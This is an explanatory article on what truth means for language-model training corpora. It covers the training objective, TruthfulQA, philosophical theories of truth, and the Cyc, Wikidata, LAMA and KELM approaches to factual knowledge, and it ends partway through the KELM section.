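# Truth in language-model training data: definitions, self-consistency and factual reliability

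## What it could mean for a training corpus to be true

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by adjusting its parameters until it is good at predicting what comes next in a *training corpus*, a collection of web pages, books, articles, computer code and other writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. People ask them factual questions, and the answers depend heavily on the corpus. But a corpus is a record of what people wrote. Some of that is false, some was true when written but no longer is, and much of it (novels, jokes, questions, recipes) was never meant as a statement of fact.

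An obvious remedy would be to make the corpus true. Researchers have tried generating training text from databases of facts, labelling documents by source, removing contradictions, and having a model rewrite an encyclopaedia. Each approach needs a working idea of what "true" means for a body of text too large for anyone to read, and these ideas differ a lot.

The first stage of training, *pretraining*, is *self-supervised*, meaning that the targets come from the text itself and nobody labels anything as true or false. The result is a *base model*. All later training is called *post-training*. It includes *fine-tuning*, which is more training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is adjusted based on a score for each one.

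### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then looks up which token did come next and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

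The penalty is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01. The average penalty over the corpus is the *cross-entropy loss*, which training lowers through many small changes to the parameters. If a given context continues with token $x$ in a fraction $q(x)$ of cases, and the model gives that token probability $p(x)$, the average loss in that context is $-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x)$. For fixed $q$ this is smallest when $p = q$, so the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the frequencies in the corpus.

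Suppose 100 documents contain the words "The capital of Australia is". In 70 of them the next word is "Sydney" and in 30 it is "Canberra". Treat each name as one token, and suppose nothing else in the documents tells them apart. If $p$ is the probability on "Sydney", the loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The slope, $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.7$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. A model that puts 99% on Canberra, the actual capital, has a loss of 3.23. The formula and its minimum would not change if the government moved to Sydney, because the calculation doesn't use any facts about Australia.

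Real documents differ in ways a model can use. If the 30 documents are atlases and the 70 are holiday blogs, the loss falls further when the model predicts "Canberra" in atlas-like text and "Sydney" in blog-like text. The example therefore shows that the training objective doesn't depend on which answer is true, but it leaves open what a model might learn from context. It also shows a limit on *calibration*, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to statements and how often statements with those probabilities are right. A probability of 0.7 on "Sydney" fits the corpus perfectly, but it fits the world only to the extent that, across many such questions, what 70% of documents assert is right about 70% of the time.

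Deleting the 70 bad documents would correct the model's answer to this question. But even a model trained on an error-free corpus gives some false answers, especially about *singleton facts*, which appear in the corpus exactly once.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call the Sydney kind of mistake an *imitative falsehood*, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They contrast it with an arithmetic error. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), but it did not learn that number from any text. A bigger model learns the distribution better, so it should make fewer arithmetic mistakes and more imitative ones. To test this, they wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, aimed at popular misconceptions. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness,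 was truthful on 58% of them, against 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the test's 817 questions by trying candidates on the largest GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right, so the score is a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax but probed no misconception, which favours imitation as the explanation. The scores are also out of date, since they describe models from 2021 and earlier, most of them base models.

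### Four accounts of truth

Calling "seven years of bad luck" false requires a standard of truth, and philosophers disagree about what that standard is. The most familiar is the correspondence theory, on which a belief or statement is true when it matches the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) sketches a modern version in which the parts of a proposition match the parts of a fact. The proposition that Ramey sings is true because there is a fact made up of Ramey and the property of singing. Database entries can have a similar structure. A *triple* is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France), and a *knowledge base* is a store of separate, explicit statements, often triples, that an editor can look up, correct and delete one by one. Under the correspondence theory, a corpus is true if every sentence in it that makes a claim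 matches a fact.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, perhaps the most damaging objection to this theory is that nobody can step outside their own mind to compare thoughts with reality, so if truth were correspondence, knowledge would be impossible. The problem is especially plain for a corpus editor, since most of the checking consists of comparing one text with another. The reply is that the objection confuses what truth is with how people find out about it. People knew that the Nile contained water long before they knew that water is H₂O. Checking one belief against all of one's other beliefs, as a rival theory might require, also hardly looks easier. The reply seems sound, but it leaves the editor with a clear definition of truth and no procedure for checking whether a text meets it.

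The coherence theory offers something closer to a procedure. It holds that a proposition is true if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains that coherence must mean more than consistency, because two propositions can each be consistent with the set and still contradict each other, and then both would have to be true. Coherence theorists therefore require either that the set entails the proposition or that the propositions support and explain one another. For a corpus, this means at least *self-consistency*, the absence of contradictions. (Machine-learning papers also use that word for an unrelated technique, a majority vote over several sampled answers.) The entailment reading leads to *deductive closure*, a set of statements together with everything that follows from them. The theory appeals to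 engineers because a program could in principle look for contradictions without consulting anything outside the corpus.

Bertrand Russell raised the standard objection in 1907: many systems of propositions are each coherent but incompatible with the rest, and coherence alone cannot determine which is true. The Philosophers' Magazine reports that this is called the "Bishop Stubbs objection", after an example of Russell's. In the encyclopedia's example, the proposition that Jane Austen died in her bed coheres with one set of propositions, while the proposition that she was hanged for murder coheres with another. Picking the system that agrees with the facts brings correspondence back in. Picking the largest or simplest system does not solve the problem either, since two systems may tie.

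A better answer from coherence theorists is that they meant only a set that people believe, and nobody believes the one with the gallows in it. In 1989 Ralph Walker asked what makes it true that people believe this set. If it is a plain fact about the world, coherence theorists seem to have conceded defeat. If it is again a matter of coherence, the gallows set can include the proposition that people believe that set. Defenders reply that they can accept that there is a fact about what people believe and still hold that the truth of any proposition, this one included, lies in coherence.

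The appeal to belief is little help with a corpus, because a novel in which Austen hangs and a biography in which she does not are both just text, and neither reliably shows who believes it. Experimenters have since built corpora containing *coherent errors*, false answers that all follow from one rule, to see how they affect a model. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* argues that philosophers dismiss the theory too glibly and that its division from correspondence needs rethinking. Coherence has at least a modest use that survives Russell's objection. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested treating it as a good but fallible test of truth, while leaving open what truth consists in.

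Pragmatists explain truth in terms of inquiry and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) sets out three versions from the American founders. For Charles Sanders Peirce, the truth is what investigators would settle on if they could investigate for ever. William James tied it to usefulness. John Dewey came to prefer the term "warranted assertibility", which a claim gains through a proper process of inquiry. A corpus that met Peirce's definition would hold only what survives all future investigation, so nobody can assemble one yet. Dewey's standard is more practical. An editor applying it would care less about each sentence than about the method behind it, and would want good *provenance*, the record of where a statement came from.

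The usual objection to James's theory is that some truths are useless and some falsehoods are useful. For example, a clock set ten minutes fast can get its owner to the station on time. James qualified his claim with "in the long run and on the whole", but he never said how long that was. Peirce's version avoids the objection because a useful falsehood need not survive inquiry, but it defines truth by the outcome of an inquiry that nobody will complete.

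Deflationists think that all of these theories look for something that isn't there. Their starting point is a schema that the logician Alfred Tarski made famous:

$$X \text{ is true if, and only if, } p$$

where a sentence goes in for $p$ and a name of that sentence for $X$. "Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. Tarski used the schema as a test, Convention T: an adequate theory of truth for a language must imply every instance of it. He also showed how to pass. For a toy language with the sentences "snow is white" and "grass is green" and the words "or" and "not", four clauses fix the truth of infinitely many sentences: one for each basic sentence, one for "or" (true if either part is) and one for "not" (true if the rest is not). Tarski left room for more to say about truth. Deflationists hold that the instances are all there is.

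The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) illustrates how two truths can lack a common explanation. Political history explains why "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true, and physics explains why "The earth revolves around the sun" is true. The word "true" is useful because it lets people generalise, as in "Everything Smith says is true". On this account, "every sentence in the corpus is true" abbreviates a very long list of claims: if the corpus contains the sentence "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela", then Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and so on for each sentence. If that is right, true sentences share no single ingredient that a filter could detect, though a filter may well detect things that tend to accompany truth, such as careful sourcing.

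Critics answer that truth is a norm. They argue that someone who asserts on good evidence that snow is green has still got something wrong, and that a merely grammatical device could not account for that. Deflationists reply that the norm for this case can be stated without mentioning truth, since it is enough that anyone who asserts that snow is green when it is not green is open to criticism. On their view, "true" is needed only to extend the rule to all assertions. Crispin Wright argues that truth must be a standard beyond warrant, because lacking warrant for a claim does not give anyone warrant for its denial, whereas a claim's not being true makes its denial true. Hartry Field accepts this further standard but maintains that the generalising role of "true" is enough to state it. A corpus editor can apply Wright's observation without settling the dispute, since it implies that failing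 to find support for a sentence is no reason to write its negation into the corpus.

### Why perfect knowledge would not be enough

Deleting every sentence that is not true from a corpus would be an ill-defined task even for an editor who knew every fact.

The first problem is fiction. Most sentences in a novel are literally false, so a corpus restricted to literal truth would exclude novels and lose much of what they show about how people talk and behave. But including them can lead a model to present fiction as fact. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov made up for his stories. Lin and colleagues count that answer as false because they require "the literal truth about the real world". By the same rule, they count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false, since it is true only within astrology.

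Putting "astrologers say that" in front of the sentence about Libras makes it true. Likewise, "My uncle says that the capital of Australia is Sydney" is true if he does say that, so the editor must keep it. But the loss applies to every token, including those inside the reported speech, so pretraining on this true sentence still rewards the model for giving "Sydney" a higher probability there. Only experiments can settle whether a model learns the "my uncle says that" frame along with the words inside it.

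Other sentences, such as "the prime minister arrived today", stop being true as time passes. Tarski's method assumes what W. V. Quine called eternal sentences, whose content does not change from one occasion of use to the next. The editor could add dates and places to every sentence, but a dated truth may be a poor answer. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an exchange in which somebody asks ChatGPT when Russia attacked Kyiv and it replies that, as of its last update in September 2021, Russia had not launched an attack. The reply is literally correct, but the survey classifies it as a factual error due to outdated information, because the attack came in February 2022.

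Some philosophers hold that "These grains of sand constitute a heap" is neither true nor false. If they are right, omniscience does not help with vague terms. Lin and colleagues handle inexact statements by scoring truth on a scale from 0 to 1 and, for most of their results, applying a cut-off. An omniscient editor would know the answer to some disputed questions, such as who wrote an anonymous pamphlet. But when people disagree about how to apply a word such as "genocide" or "planet", or about what matters most, there may be no further fact to know.

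Value judgements are the hardest case, because the editor needs a philosophical position to decide how to edit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four positions that a correspondence theorist might take towards moral claims, and each yields a different corpus. A noncognitivist thinks that "one ought to return phone calls" expresses an attitude or a command and has no truth value, so the requirement of truth doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to questions and recipes. An error theorist thinks that all such claims are false and deletes them. A reductionist keeps the ones that match certain social facts. The last option is to accept that there are moral facts and edit the corpus to match them.

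Working researchers mostly avoid these questions. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues restrict their survey to undisputed facts with a clear meaning and a determinable truth value, and set aside minor errors in otherwise reliable sources. This is sensible for a survey, but it leaves out most of what an editor of a real corpus would have to decide.

### Sentences, corpora, answers and speakers

A corpus can be inaccurate as a whole even if every sentence in it is true. If it reported every shark attack but no uneventful swims, it would make swimming in the sea seem far more dangerous than it is, and a model that matches the frequencies in its training data would reproduce that distortion. An accurate corpus needs the right coverage and proportions as well as true sentences. It may also contain falsehoods, as long as it identifies them as false.

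Truthfulness in a model's output is a separate property. Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful exactly when it asserts no false statement. A model that replies "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful by this definition, so they also score whether answers are informative. The best model's answers were both truthful and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the human participant. *Abstention*, answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, therefore counts as truthful, while Wang and colleagues classify the same reply as "non-factual but non-hallucinated". They also use *hallucination* in an unusual way. The word most often means a plausible but false statement produced by a model, but in their scheme a factually correct output can be hallucinated if it strays from what the prompt asked for. Scores from papers that define these terms differently are not directly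 comparable.

Honesty is a property of speakers, and it depends on whether they say what they believe, regardless of whether what they say is true. Asking whether a model is honest therefore assumes that it has something like beliefs, and Lin and colleagues note that it would be hard to determine systematically whether a model "knows" an answer that it fails to give. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital because 70 documents gave that answer is untruthful. Whether it is also dishonest depends on whether anything inside it represents Canberra as the right answer.

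### The "bullshit" argument

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that what ChatGPT does should be called bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, rather than lying or hallucinating. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the passage in which Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is trying to do, and what he says may be true.

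Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design suggests that it intends to produce likely, human-sounding text. They accept that likely text will often be true, because people are right more often than chance, but reply that a human bullshitter is often right too. They also accept that a rock is equally indifferent to truth, but answer that a rock does not produce sentences that look like assertions. They are more cautious about the charge of hard bullshit, because it depends on contested views about whether a program can have intentions.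 They also have a practical objection to the word "hallucination", which suggests a malfunction of perception even though the same process produces the true answers and the false ones.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that the argument misapplies Frankfurt's concept to a system that is not an agent. It proposes analysing the structure of such models instead, and locates the danger in simulated expertise without logical grounding. The objection has some force, because in the passage that Language Log quotes, Frankfurt says that the bullshitter *necessarily* attempts to deceive people about his enterprise, and the soft kind of bullshit drops that requirement. The objection does not undermine the observation about indifference to truth, though, and the Sydney calculation shows that pretraining is indifferent in this way. The observation fits post-training less well, because developers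 can reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones. How far a model then tracks the truth is an empirical question that a definition of "bullshit" cannot settle.

### What stands in for truth in practice

No project that builds or cleans a corpus waits for philosophers to agree. Each picks something it can measure.

- A trusted reference. The researcher chooses a source and counts a statement as true if the source contains it. Wang and colleagues name dictionaries, Wikipedia and textbooks. This is correspondence at one remove, and where the reference is wrong or out of date the method will mark the error as correct.
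- Agreement among sources. What most documents assert counts as true. It has a little of Peirce's consensus in it, without the inquiry that was supposed to produce the consensus, and 70 blogs that copied one another are really one witness. Weighting sources by their reliability helps, but somebody then has to supply the weights.
- Internal consistency. This needs no outside source. A contradiction proves that at least one of two statements is false and is silent on which, and a set with no contradictions may be Austen on the gallows.
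- A checkable answer. The researcher sticks to questions that somebody can settle by calculation, by running a program or against a prepared key. Many tests of this sort use *closed-book questions*, which the model must answer from its parameters, without search or documents. It is the firmest of the substitutes where it applies, but it does not reach most of what a corpus contains.

In practice these definitions overlap. TruthfulQA has a prepared answer key, and each entry has a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page. Two outside researchers who answered samples of the questions appeared to disagree with 6 to 7% of the key, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of this disagreement was due to haste.

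## Cyc and Wikidata: facts kept as explicit statements

Researchers were building knowledge bases decades before anyone trained a chat assistant on the web. The most ambitious was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 and his company Cycorp took over. The largest public one is Wikidata, a free database that volunteers have edited since 2012.

### How Cyc works

Lenat wanted to capture common sense, the knowledge that writers leave out because readers already have it. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat". Encyclopedias rarely contain such sentences, so Cyc's staff of *ontologists* wrote them by hand in CycL, a formal language based on predicate logic. "People love their children" becomes

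$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{Person}(x)\wedge\text{parent}(x,y)\Rightarrow\text{loves}(x,y)\big)$$

where $x$ stands for the parent and $y$ for the child, $\forall$ means "for every", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies".

Ontologists looked for missing knowledge by reading ordinary text and finding places where a reader needs facts that the text doesn't state. If a sentence says that someone led a horse into a barn while "its head" was wet, a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse, whereas in "its roof" it would refer to the barn. The ontologist would record that horses have heads, generalise this to animals, and add that an animal has only one head and doesn't share it.

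An *inference engine* is a program that derives new statements from existing ones. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To determine whether the person is smiling, the engine assumes that they aren't and looks for a contradiction. Daughters are children and people love their children, so the person loves her. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and the person knows about it because they saw it. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and they smile when they are happy. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes, and the steps also serve as the explanation.

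Each deduction is valid, but premises like "people love their children" are only true by default, so long chains of deductions are less reliable. If an argument uses 100 independent premises and each holds 99% of the time, all of them hold only 37% of the time. Cyc's builders at first gave each assertion a numerical certainty, but found that people were making the numbers up. They switched to having the engine collect arguments for and against each answer and rank them by rules, such as preferring the more specific argument. For example, if most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, the engine concludes that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque.

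A few general rules can replace many specific ones. Telling Cyc separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, would take around 100 million rules. The ontologists instead loaded the biological classification and added one rule, which is to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other. The statements that follow logically from Cyc's assertions (their deductive closure) therefore vastly outnumber the ones that people typed in.

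Cyc never computes everything that follows from its statements. It relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one for balancing chemical equations. Lenat reports in a footnote that Cycorp turned off the general theorem prover, meant as a last resort, after it timed out on over a million queries in a row. A statement may therefore still follow from what Cyc contains even when Cyc fails to derive it.

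### Microtheories

Cyc's early developers put all their assertions into one common pool. In classical logic, a single contradiction makes such a pool useless. Suppose it contains both "Vampires exist" and "Vampires do not exist". The first statement implies that either vampires exist or Sydney is the capital of Australia. Together with the second, this implies that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The same two steps prove any sentence, so the closure of an inconsistent set (everything that follows from it) contains every statement and its negation.

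By 1989 Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, and keeping them all consistent with one another had become very hard. Often both sides of a conflict were right in different contexts, so deleting one would not have worked. For example, you can usually see other people's noses, but not in total darkness. Cyc's developers therefore divided the knowledge base into *microtheories*, which are contexts with their own assumptions. Assertions within a microtheory should be consistent with one another, but they may contradict assertions elsewhere. Cyc can name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer in its real-world context that there are none. To import an assertion from one context into another, the system must also import any assumptions that the two don't share.

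Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021), a marketing document, compares this to how people treat the ground as flat in everyday life although they know the Earth is round. Neighbouring contexts mostly agree. When a chain of reasoning reaches distant contexts and runs into a contradiction, the engine stops following that chain. A software tool also warns ontologists when a new assertion seems to contradict an old one, and they often resolve the conflict by assigning the two assertions to different years.

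Microtheories offer a neat way to handle fiction in a corpus. According to Doug Foxvog, a former ontological architect at Cycorp, the context for a novel can include general science and add whatever is true only in the story. Contexts for religions work in a similar way. A microtheory in which Jane Austen was hanged could be perfectly consistent. It would be fiction because an ontologist decided to keep it out of the real-world context, which is a decision no consistency check can make.

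### Size and cost

In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had about a million hand-entered assertions after a person-century of work. By 2021 Cycorp claimed more than 25 million assertions and 1.5 million concepts, which had taken over 2,000 person-years and $250 million. That comes to about $10 and ten minutes of work per assertion, including software development. Larger teams generally got less done in total because their work lost coherence.

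Copeland's *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* notes that in 1990 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha gave the project only a 50 to 60% chance of success. Cycorp points to hundreds of deployments for companies and government agencies. In *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary, Yuxi Liu finds no evidence of the general intelligence that Lenat hoped for. The system is proprietary, so outsiders have had little chance to check. Even Marcus's warm tribute, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, calls this Cyc's biggest problem from an academic perspective.

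### Wikidata's statements

Wikidata does much less reasoning than Cyc, but anyone can read and edit it. Each item has a number (Paris is Q90), and so does each property (date of birth is P569). The core of a *statement* is a triple, to which editors can add qualifiers, references and a rank. *Qualifiers* give detail, such as the dates between which a city was a capital. *References* identify sources. The *rank* marks the statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. The simplest queries return the preferred statements if there are any, otherwise the normal ones, and leave out deprecated ones. Wikidata can therefore hold conflicting statements, and editors can keep a known error from a reputable source as a deprecated statement, which discourages others from adding it again.

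A bare triple can't record any of this. In a mailing-list post about RDF, the web's standard format for triples, Hayes (2002) complained that users had no way to agree with a claim, disagree with it or even question it. He thought RDF worked as if all the world's data were consistent, a requirement that nobody had intended and that he called "obviously slightly insane".

A Wikidata statement with a reference records that a particular source gives a particular value. That record can be true even when the value is wrong, just as "My uncle says that the capital of Australia is Sydney" can be true. Wikidata does not certify that the value is correct. A high rank reflects the judgement of whoever set it, and many statements have no reference or cite only an edition of Wikipedia.

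### One disputed date in three systems

Louis Armstrong gave his date of birth as 4 July 1900. In the 1980s a researcher found a baptismal register in New Orleans with the date 4 August 1901. Most reference works now follow the register, but many older works use the date he gave.

An ontologist who entered both dates in one microtheory would create a contradiction, because a person is born only once. In Cyc, the ontologist would instead put the first date in a microtheory for Armstrong's beliefs and the second in one for the parish records. To decide which date is correct, the engine would need a way to compare the argument that people usually know their own birthdays with the argument that priests usually know roughly how old a baby is. The ontologist might add a rule that prefers records made at the time to later recollections. A user who asked why Cyc answered "1901" would see that rule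 and could reject it.

A Wikidata editor can enter both dates, each with its own reference, and mark the 1901 date as preferred. A simple query then returns 1901, and a query for all ranks returns both. If another editor swaps the ranks, the page history records who did it and when.

As with Sydney and Canberra, a language model without other context gives the highest probability to the date that most often follows "Louis Armstrong was born on" in its training documents. A large model may also have learned from biographies that the date is disputed. It can then explain the dispute much more fully than two Wikidata entries do, including why Armstrong might have liked having a Fourth of July birthday. But its answer can depend on the wording of the question, and there is no single record of the date for an editor to correct.

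### What a knowledge base offers

- Every entity has a fixed identity. Q90 is the French capital, and Paris in Texas has another number. A language model receives the same five letters for both and has to infer from the context which one is meant.
- Each statement can carry its provenance. Lenat and Marcus describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of an odd answer and got a reference to an article that did not exist, in a real journal, by people who had published there. The model had generated the reference in the same way as the answer.
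- Constraints catch some errors automatically. In 1995 a Cyc prototype could flag employees in a personnel table whose hiring dates came before their births. Wikidata warns editors about people with two equally ranked dates of birth, though it lets them save the page. Next-token training has no such check.
- An editor can correct a single fact, and every later query will use the new value. In a model the same parameters serve many facts at once. Researchers have developed methods for editing one fact in a trained model, and they have to work to limit the effect on the others.
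- Deleting a statement removes it, as long as the software also withdraws any conclusions that it derived from it. Deleting a sentence from a corpus does nothing to a model that has already learned from it.
- A query can list every answer on record, such as all the countries that border Germany. A model can write such a list too, but nothing in its parameters marks the list as complete.

A knowledge base can also distinguish "not recorded" from "false", depending on how people interpret missing statements. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a missing statement is treated as false, which suits an airline timetable, where no entry means no flight. Under the *open-world assumption*, it is treated as unknown. Wikidata needs the open-world assumption because a person with no children listed may still have some. Editors enter "no value" to record that someone had no children, and "unknown value"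 when a value exists but nobody knows it. Mistakes are still easy to make. For example, a search for people without a date of death returns both living people and dead people whose dates nobody has entered.

A language model has no such distinction built in. It may give a sentence a low probability because the sentence is false, the topic is rare or the wording is odd. Post-training can train it to answer "I don't know", but somebody has to find out which questions it can't answer correctly.

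### What a knowledge base lacks

Cyc's obvious weakness is coverage. Lenat and Marcus admit that after four decades it is often "not deep and broad enough", and that most of the specific facts it uses come from outside databases and websites. To correct the corpus about Australia's capital, Cyc would have had to look up the answer in such a source.

Triples also lose a lot of meaning. Cycorp gives the example that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream, which CycL expresses as a relation with seven parts. CycL can also represent sentences such as "Israel believes that Syria wants the U.N. to expect that...". Wikidata's qualifiers recover some of this detail, but they cannot replace a paragraph of explanation.

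Databases also handle unforeseen questions badly. If a database calls a relation "works-for" and someone queries "is-working-for", they get nothing. Users of a language model can ask in their own words about things that no designer anticipated. Finally, to keep a database current, somebody has to enter each change or build software that does. In *Unsupervised Improvement of Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Sadeq, Kang and colleagues (2023) propose improving the model's own training, partly because such resources are costly and don't exist for some languages and fields. Turning triples into training sentences, as the KELM project did, gives a model the facts but not the system built around them.

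### The claim that a model could take over

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base. They built a test called LAMA, which turns facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap and scores a point if the right one comes first. The large version of BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia and books, performed best. The researchers gave it no further training for the test.

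For comparison, they ran a program that extracts triples from text, gave it sentences known to express the facts, and stored its output in a knowledge base. They also helped it match names to the right entities. A simpler baseline always guessed the most common answer for each relation. The scores are percentages.

| Source of facts | Number of facts | Most common answer | Extracted knowledge base | BERT-large |
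|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx (41 Wikidata relations) | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 11,458 | 4.8 | not tested | 19.2 |

Petroni and colleagues concluded that models trained on ever larger corpora might become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text. That conclusion doesn't extend to Wikidata, which would score close to 100% on the T-REx facts because they come from it. BERT matched an automatic extraction program that did badly, and guessing the most common answer got two thirds of BERT's score. BERT did best on relations with one answer per subject, such as capitals (74.5%), and far worse on those with many answers (24.3%), and it scored 1.4% on dates of birth.

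Many of BERT-large's mistakes were plausible. It gave Rome and Florence about 17% each as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. Petroni and colleagues warn that the model may have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences. A later version of the test, described in *K-Adapter* (2020), leaves out questions that are easy to answer from names alone, such as where somebody with an Italian-sounding name was born. In *CoLAKE* (2020), this cut the smaller BERT's score on the Google-RE facts from 11.4 to 5.7, which supports the warning.

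Other follow-ups raised the scores. LAMA uses one wording per relation, so it gives only a lower bound on what a model can recall. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that varied wordings improve BERT's results significantly, and *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) reports that giving the model a relevant passage to read does too. Sadeq and colleagues changed the training, hiding informative words more often and penalising mistakes on them up to five times as heavily. The average score on the T-REx facts rose from 0.578 to 0.625, where a correct answer scores 1 if ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on. The method gives more weight to names and other specific words, whether or not the text around them is true.

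All of these scores come from models that are tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence of how many facts a model can recall today. They also leave most of the inventory above untested. LAMA has no questions that require a source or a full list, and when a question has several right answers, the scoring removes all but one from the candidates.

### Combining the two

Lenat and Marcus want to use both kinds of system, because language models are fluent and broad while Cyc can show its reasoning and sources. They suggest that Cyc could check a model's claims and supply explanations. It could also generate millions or billions of default-true statements for models to train on, including things people never bother to write, such as that people believe cats can breathe. It could filter falsehoods out of a training corpus or, better, repair them by adding the right context. The language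 model could help translate English into CycL.

They present this as a plan and report no test of a combined system. They acknowledge that Cyc would need to understand English much better than it does to filter a corpus. Translation by language models was also unreliable at the time. When GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object into CycL, it represented a date as the thing doing the touching. The generated statements would also only be true by default, so a model trained on them would learn the rules without most of the exceptions.

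People who expect learning at scale to be enough can reply that other methods have beaten hand-built knowledge before. Rich Sutton argued this in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", citing chess, Go and speech recognition. Lenat's own examples also support their view. In 1995 he asked how a program could tell who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and claimed that statistics do not resolve such questions. Language models now resolve them routinely without hand-written rules about police. Many of the blunders that Lenat and Marcus collected came from 2023 chatbots, although *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) maintains that models have remained untrustworthy.

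The case for scale looks strong on common sense but much weaker on provenance and deletion, because a model trained on more text is more likely to be right about Armstrong's birthday but still keeps no record of where the date came from. A model that queries a store of facts while it writes could combine common sense with facts that can be traced and deleted, and the store could cost far less than Cyc.

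## KELM: a knowledge graph rewritten as training text

The most literal way to give a language model the contents of Wikidata is to write them out as English sentences and add these to its training corpus. Google researchers converted the whole English part of Wikidata into sentences, producing the KELM corpus, which Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020) describe in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*. A *knowledge graph* is a knowledge base of triples viewed as a network, with entities as the nodes and relations as the links.

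KELM's standard of truth is a trusted reference. In a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google's researchers call knowledge graphs "factual in nature" because the information usually comes from more trusted sources, and filters and human editors remove incorrect content. In *KELM*, a post announcing the project, Shakeri and Agarwal (2021) also complain that ordinary text may state facts "in wordy sentences in many different ways". Later experiments suggest that models learn facts largely through this variety of wording.

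Earlier methods of injecting facts changed the model or its training task. K-Adapter added small modules, called adapters, to a trained model and trained them on facts, leaving the model's original parameters unchanged. *Position* (2026) describes one method that used a knowledge graph to choose which entities to mask, so that the model was trained to predict important names, and another that replaced correct entities with wrong ones to improve the model's ability to judge factual consistency. KELM needs no special model or training task, because any model that trains on text can train on its sentences.

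### From triples to sentences

Agarwal and colleagues first needed examples of triples paired with sentences that express them. For each entity, their program searched the opening section of its Wikipedia article for sentences that mention the object of one of its triples. The program did not check whether a sentence expressed the triple's relation, because the researchers assumed that an article's opening mostly describes how its subject relates to the things it mentions. The program matched 16.1 million of 45.6 million triples to about 8 million sentences, covering 663 of 1,522 relations.

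The researchers then fine-tuned T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, to write each sentence from its matched triples. Wikipedia's sentences often contain more than the matched triples do, so the model learned to add information that wasn't in the triples. For example, when given only the birth and death dates of Neff Maiava, an American Samoan wrestler, it described him as "an Albanian actor". The researchers reduced such errors with a short second round of fine-tuning on WebNLG, a small dataset in which each sentence contains exactly what its triples do.

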